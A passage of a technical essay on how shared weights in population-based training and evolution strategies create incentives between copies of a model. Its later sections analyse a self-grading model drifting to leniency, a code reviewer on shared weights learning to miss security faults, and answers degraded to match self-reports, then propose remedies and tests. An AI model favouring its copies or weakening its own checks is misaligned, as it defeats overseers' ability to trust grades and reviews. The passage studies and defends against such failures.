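Klijn and Eiben also tested a genetic algorithm in which each member played the best members of the last three generations. The previous winner stayed in the population, so it met itself in one of its three pairings. This one self-pairing hardly matters among 200 Pong players, but it shows that the answer to the fourth question can depend on a single line of the algorithm.

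### Teams in Capture the Flag

*Population-based training* (PBT) trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used PBT to train 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

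Each agent had its own weights and learned by reinforcement learning from an internal reward that assigned points to game events such as captures. PBT adjusted these point values and other settings, and selected agents by how often their teams won. Teammates and opponents came from the same population, with a preference for agents of similar skill. On average, a team of two agents captured 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans. After twelve hours of practice against a fixed pair of agents, two professional game testers won only a quarter of their games.

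The inner learning was per-seat, because each agent learned from its own actions and rewards. The selection step is less clear-cut. When PBT replaces a weak agent with a copy of a strong one, the two start with the same weights and similar skill, so matchmaking may well put them in the same games. Agents in the same game would then be more closely related, in the biological sense, than random members of the population.

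A simple model suggests that this would do little harm. Suppose that each of four players adds its skill to its team's result, and that a team's payoff is its own total minus the other team's. An agent's skill then has an own-seat slope of +1, its teammate's skill adds +1, and each opponent's subtracts 1. If all three other players share a change with correlation $\rho$, the slope becomes

$$1 + \rho\,(1 - 1 - 1) = 1 - \rho.$$

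Relatedness weakens the selection for skill but can't reverse it. The agents' teamwork is also poor evidence of any effect through copies, because a teammate's success raised an agent's own score whether or not the two were related.

### Evolved rewards in groups of five

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) uses two games in which a player's own payoff conflicts with the group's. In both, five players collect apples on a grid. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the field to clean a polluted aquifer, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so a group that picks too many destroys its own supply.

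Reinforcement learning trained each agent on the apples it collected plus an extra reward. A tiny neural network, the reward network, calculated the extra reward from all five players' recent or expected rewards. PBT evolved the reward networks alongside a population of 50 agents. The table gives results for the version that used recent rewards.

| Reward network | Choice of group | Result in Cleanup | Result in Harvest |
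|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 | about 400 |
| None | By cooperativeness | 0 | about 400 |
| One per agent | Random | no better | moderately better |
| One per agent | By cooperativeness | very high | very high |
| One for the whole group | Random | very high | very high |

When each agent had its own reward network, each variant filled one seat in a group with randomly chosen partners, and its own apples determined its score. Wang and colleagues report that the networks generally evolved to be selfish, as the own-seat term predicts.

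The program ranked agents by how cooperatively they had recently behaved, such as by time spent cleaning, and grouped those with similar rankings. No variant filled two seats, but cooperative agents now met cooperative partners, and this similarity acts like relatedness in Hamilton's rule. Grouping alone was not enough, since agents without a reward network stayed at the baseline. The reinforcement learning between selection steps rewarded only an agent's own apples, so it probably undid whatever cooperation selection had favoured.

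In the last condition, five different policy networks shared one reward network, which was scored by the group's total return. The policy networks still competed, because each was selected on its own return. Wang and colleagues credit the combination of a shared reward network and a collective score. But if the program assigns players to positions at random, scoring the shared networks by a single player's apples would have ranked them in the same order on average, though with more noise. The experiment didn't test that scoring method, so it can't show whether sharing alone would have been enough in practice.

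A designer can also write other players' interests into the reward. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) gave each of 64 learners a string of six binary "genes". In a prisoner's dilemma, a learner received its own payoff plus its partner's payoff times the share of genes they had in common. Learners cooperated with partners when this share exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit, and always defected without the extra term. The genes were only labels, and every learner updated its own table of action values, so cooperation came from whose payoffs the reward counted (the third question) and not from shared changes.

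### The same learner at a later time

An outer selection loop can also reward behaviour that the inner learner would ignore, even without copies. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. The agent was *myopic*, meaning it learned only from the current round's reward, so it should defect every time. Agents trained with simple learning algorithms mostly defected, though those trained with Q-learning did not always do so. When PBT was added as an outer loop, the agents often cooperated.

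The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows why. At a cooperation probability of 0.5, cooperating more in the current round changes that round's reward at a rate of −1.5. PBT, however, judges a learner after an interval of many rounds. If the learner cooperates more throughout an interval of $T$ rounds, its previous move is also more cooperative in every round except the first. The slope of its average reward is then

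$$-1.5 + 3.5\,\frac{T-1}{T},$$

which is −1.5 for one round, +0.25 for two and +1.65 for ten.

This is the same sum of an own-seat term and a copy term, with the learner's past self in the other seat. Here, the earlier move changes the situation the learner meets next, so an ordinary policy gradient would include the same benefit if it counted later rewards. Counting later rewards makes no difference between copies in a one-shot game, because neither player's move affects what the other observes.

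Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. Several learners rotate through copies of the environment, so each one faces a situation that another learner left behind. This is like replacing the clone with a stranger in the robot experiments. Context swapping removed the unwanted cooperation in the simple tests, but it did not work well in a simulation of content recommendation, where PBT had produced earlier, faster and larger shifts in users' interests.

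Their vocabulary is also useful for copies. An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

### Language models that work alone

The ES experiments of Qiu and colleagues involve no copies. In their arithmetic task, a perturbed language model combines given numbers to reach a target, and a program checks the answer. No other model's output affects the score, so the full derivative equals the own-seat term.

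ES improved a Qwen model with three billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5% correct, while the best policy gradient reached 32.5%. It improved a Llama model with eight billion weights from 8.1% to 61.2%, while the best policy gradient reached 51.3%. Qiu and colleagues tuned the policy gradients separately for each model but used one configuration for all ES runs. They also found that models trained with ES were less likely to exploit flaws in the reward. That finding concerns rewards for a single response, and it may not hold if a copy of the model produces the reward.

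Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL, a form of ES that uses far less memory because it replaces the noise for each weight matrix with the product of two thin matrices. They report large speedups over plain ES in multi-agent reinforcement learning and suggest training whole systems of language models end to end, including their interactions with other agents. If every role in such a system uses the same perturbation, that perturbation's score will contain a copy term.

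*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) indicates that EGGROLL's low-rank noise is accurate enough for this purpose. Kaya and Hashemi prove that it gives the exact gradient for quadratic objectives. In a linear model with weight matrices 4,096 wide, rank-one noise adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance. Their version of the method needs one evaluation per direction, while EGGROLL needs two. With equal training time and models of up to 14 billion weights, it did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none.

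### Answers and self-reports trained together

A single language model occupies several seats when one score depends on more than one of its *calls* (separate runs on separate prompts). *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* describes such a case. The model receives the same trivia question in two calls. In one it answers the question, and in the other it reports "yes" or "no" on whether it knows the answer. Neither call has access to the other's text. The score is 1 point for a correct answer, plus 1 point if the report matches the result ("yes" with a correct answer or "no" with a wrong one).

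Take one question, and let $c$ be the probability of a correct answer and $m$ the probability of "yes". The expected score is

$$c + cm + (1-c)(1-m) = 1 - m + 2cm.$$

Its slope in $c$ is $2m$, which is never negative, so training does not push the model toward worse answers. Its slope in $m$ is $2c - 1$, which favours "yes" when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

Without the point for correctness, the slope in $c$ becomes $2m - 1$, which is negative whenever the model is likely to say "no". On such questions, the model can raise its score by getting the answer wrong. The experiment produced this failure, as the reward intended for the self-report also trained the answers. With the same training settings and a reward only for matching reports, the model replied "I don't know" to every trivia question. At a lower learning rate, its accuracy still fell from 42.9% to 35.7%.

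The full reward worked much better. The researchers measured self-knowledge by how much more often a model says "yes" about its right answers than about its wrong ones. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is moderate. ES with 32 perturbed models per step raised the score from 0.20 to 0.93 for a model with 1.5 billion weights and from 0.29 to 1.02 for one with 3 billion.

The case for using ES rests on a stronger claim, that backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradient, "cannot compute gradients across independent inference passes". This is true in the narrow sense that no chain of derivatives connects the answer to the report, because the answer never enters the call that produces the report. But the joint likelihood-ratio estimator doesn't need such a chain. Backpropagation can compute the gradient of the log-probability of each call's text separately, and the estimator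 multiplies the sum of these gradients by the shared score.

The calculation is easy to check at $c = m = 0.5$, where the four outcomes are equally likely. They score 2 (right, "yes"), 1 (right, "no"), 1 (wrong, "no") and 0 (wrong, "yes"). The log-probability of a right answer has slope +2 in $c$, and the log-probability of a wrong answer has slope −2. Multiplying each score by its slope and averaging gives (4 + 2 − 2 + 0)/4 = 1, which equals $2m$. The same calculation for the report gives 0, which equals $2c - 1$. Standard gradients can therefore estimate both slopes.

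The paper's comparison also contradicts the strong version of the claim. GRPO raised the measure of self-knowledge to 0.70 for the smaller model and 0.87 for the larger one. ES scored higher on both, and used less than a quarter of GRPO's computation for the smaller model. For the larger model, ES also raised accuracy on the trivia questions from 35.7% to 51.2%, while GRPO left it at 35.0%. We would expect this pattern if GRPO had rewarded only the self-reports, although poorly chosen settings could also produce it. The results favour ES over the policy gradients that the researchers tried, but they don't show that a gradient method must fail.

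### A model that answers and also grades

The risk is greater if one call judges another. For example, a developer with too few human graders might let the model grade its own answers. One call writes an answer and another passes or fails it. The answer scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the grading call receives no reward.

Let the answer be correct with probability $c$. The grader passes 90% of correct answers and a fraction $w$ of wrong ones. The expected score is

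$$S = 0.9c + w(1-c).$$

At $c = 0.4$ and $w = 0.2$, the score is 0.48. Its slope is $0.9 - w = 0.7$ as answers improve and $1 - c = 0.6$ as the grader becomes more lenient. Whether training follows the second slope depends on the estimator.

| Training method | Slope for correct answers | Slope for passing wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| ES, same noise in both calls | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| ES, noise in the answering call only | 0.7 | 0 |
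| Policy gradient, grade credited to the answer's text | 0.7 | 0 |
| Policy gradient, grade credited to both calls' text | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With the same noise in both calls, a perturbation that makes the grader more lenient raises the answer's score, so the update moves towards leniency. If $w$ climbs to 0.9 and the answers don't improve, the score rises from 0.48 to 0.90 while accuracy stays at 40%. The grader then passes right and wrong answers equally often, so the slope for correct answers has dropped to zero. The risk is smaller for a model that answers well from the start, because the slope for leniency is only 0.1 when $c = 0.9$.

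Rewarding each instance only for its own result does not confine the training pressure to that instance, which matters for safety. Suppose one call writes code and another, run on the same weights, looks for security faults. If the first call loses points for every reported fault, shared noise favours weights that make the reviewer miss faults, even if the two calls never communicate or recognise each other. A developer who reads only the reward definitions would not see any reward for missing faults. A policy gradient can create the same pressure if it credits a task's final score to everything the model wrote during the task, including its reviews.

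### Ways to keep the grader out of the score

The simplest remedy is to perturb the model in only one role. The answering call uses noisy weights and the grading call uses the current weights without noise, as in the Atari experiments of Klijn and Eiben. The score then doesn't measure how the noise affects the grader's leniency. However, the program has to keep two versions of the model or switch between them, and training both roles takes twice as many evaluations.

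A frozen partner goes further, with an older checkpoint or a separate model doing all the grading and never changing during training. This also uses more memory, and the grader does not improve. If it has a weakness, such as passing confident answers, the answering model can learn to exploit it. Replacing the frozen grader from time to time limits the damage, but each replacement brings in any changes to the shared weights.

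If the two roles have independent noise, both can learn from the same evaluation, provided that each role's score multiplies only its own noise. Thin noise matrices make it practical to use separate versions of the weights. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-one perturbation consists of 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The remaining drawback is extra variance, since the grader's noise now affects the answer's score. If perturbed models grade each other and the program subtracts the population's mean score, the tournament result also applies, and a model gains slightly by failing its rivals' answers, whether those answers are right or wrong.

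For a policy gradient, the equivalent remedy is to leave the grader's text out of the sum of log-probabilities that is multiplied by the answer's score, which adds almost no work.

If some correct answers are known, the developer can also reward the grader for accuracy. In the example, passing more wrong answers raises the answer's score at a rate of $1-c$ and lowers the grader's accuracy at the same rate. With equal weights and shared noise, these effects cancel, so the grader's reward must have more weight than the answer's to make the grader stricter.

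Calls should not always be isolated. If one call writes notes for another, the quality of the notes shows only in the later call's result, so the note-taker would go untrained without credit for that result. It makes more sense to share credit between calls that should work together and to isolate calls that check the work of others.

None of these methods completely protects a grader that shares weights with the answering model. An update that improves the answers may change the grading as a side effect, and so may the random part of an ES update. The grader can therefore become lenient even though the score no longer favours leniency. A developer can detect this by regularly having the model grade a fixed set of answers with known marks.

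### Training pressure and motives

A positive copy term describes how scores depend on weights, not whether a model wants its copies to succeed. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, it shows that an incentive is present. The training method determines whether the incentive is revealed, and only the model's behaviour can show whether the model pursues it. Attributing a motive to the model is a further claim about why it behaves that way.

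If the grader does become lenient, it may have lowered its standards for everyone, it may favour a style of writing that happens to be its own, or it may represent the fact that a copy wrote the answer and would benefit from a pass. If every answer in training came from a copy, all three policies earn the same score, so training can't select between them. They differ only when the model grades somebody else's answers.

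Selective treatment is possible in principle. The learners of Rosseau and colleagues could identify their opponents, and they cooperated with similar ones while defecting against the rest. They had a reward that made this worthwhile, so the experiment does not tell us whether a language model trained among its copies would do the same. For that, an experimenter would need tests such as these:

- **Change the author.** Let the model grade wrong answers by its copies and equally wrong answers by other models, before and after training. If its pass rate rises from 20% to 60% for both, it has become lenient in general. If the rate rises only for copies, it treats them differently.
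- **Change the label.** Attribute the same text to a copy in one prompt and to another model in the next. Since the text is identical, any difference must come from the label.
- **Change the consequence.** State in the prompt that a pass will lower the author's score. A model with a mere habit of passing answers will go on doing so, while one that acts on the author's interest should become stricter.
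- **Change the training.** Repeat the run from the same starting weights with noise in the answering call only, using several random seeds. If the grader becomes just as lenient, shared noise was not the cause.

Changing the author or the label can show how the model distinguishes copies from strangers, and repeating the training can show where the leniency came from. Changing the consequences comes closest to testing motive, but the model might become stricter simply because the prompt suggests that passing an answer is harmful.
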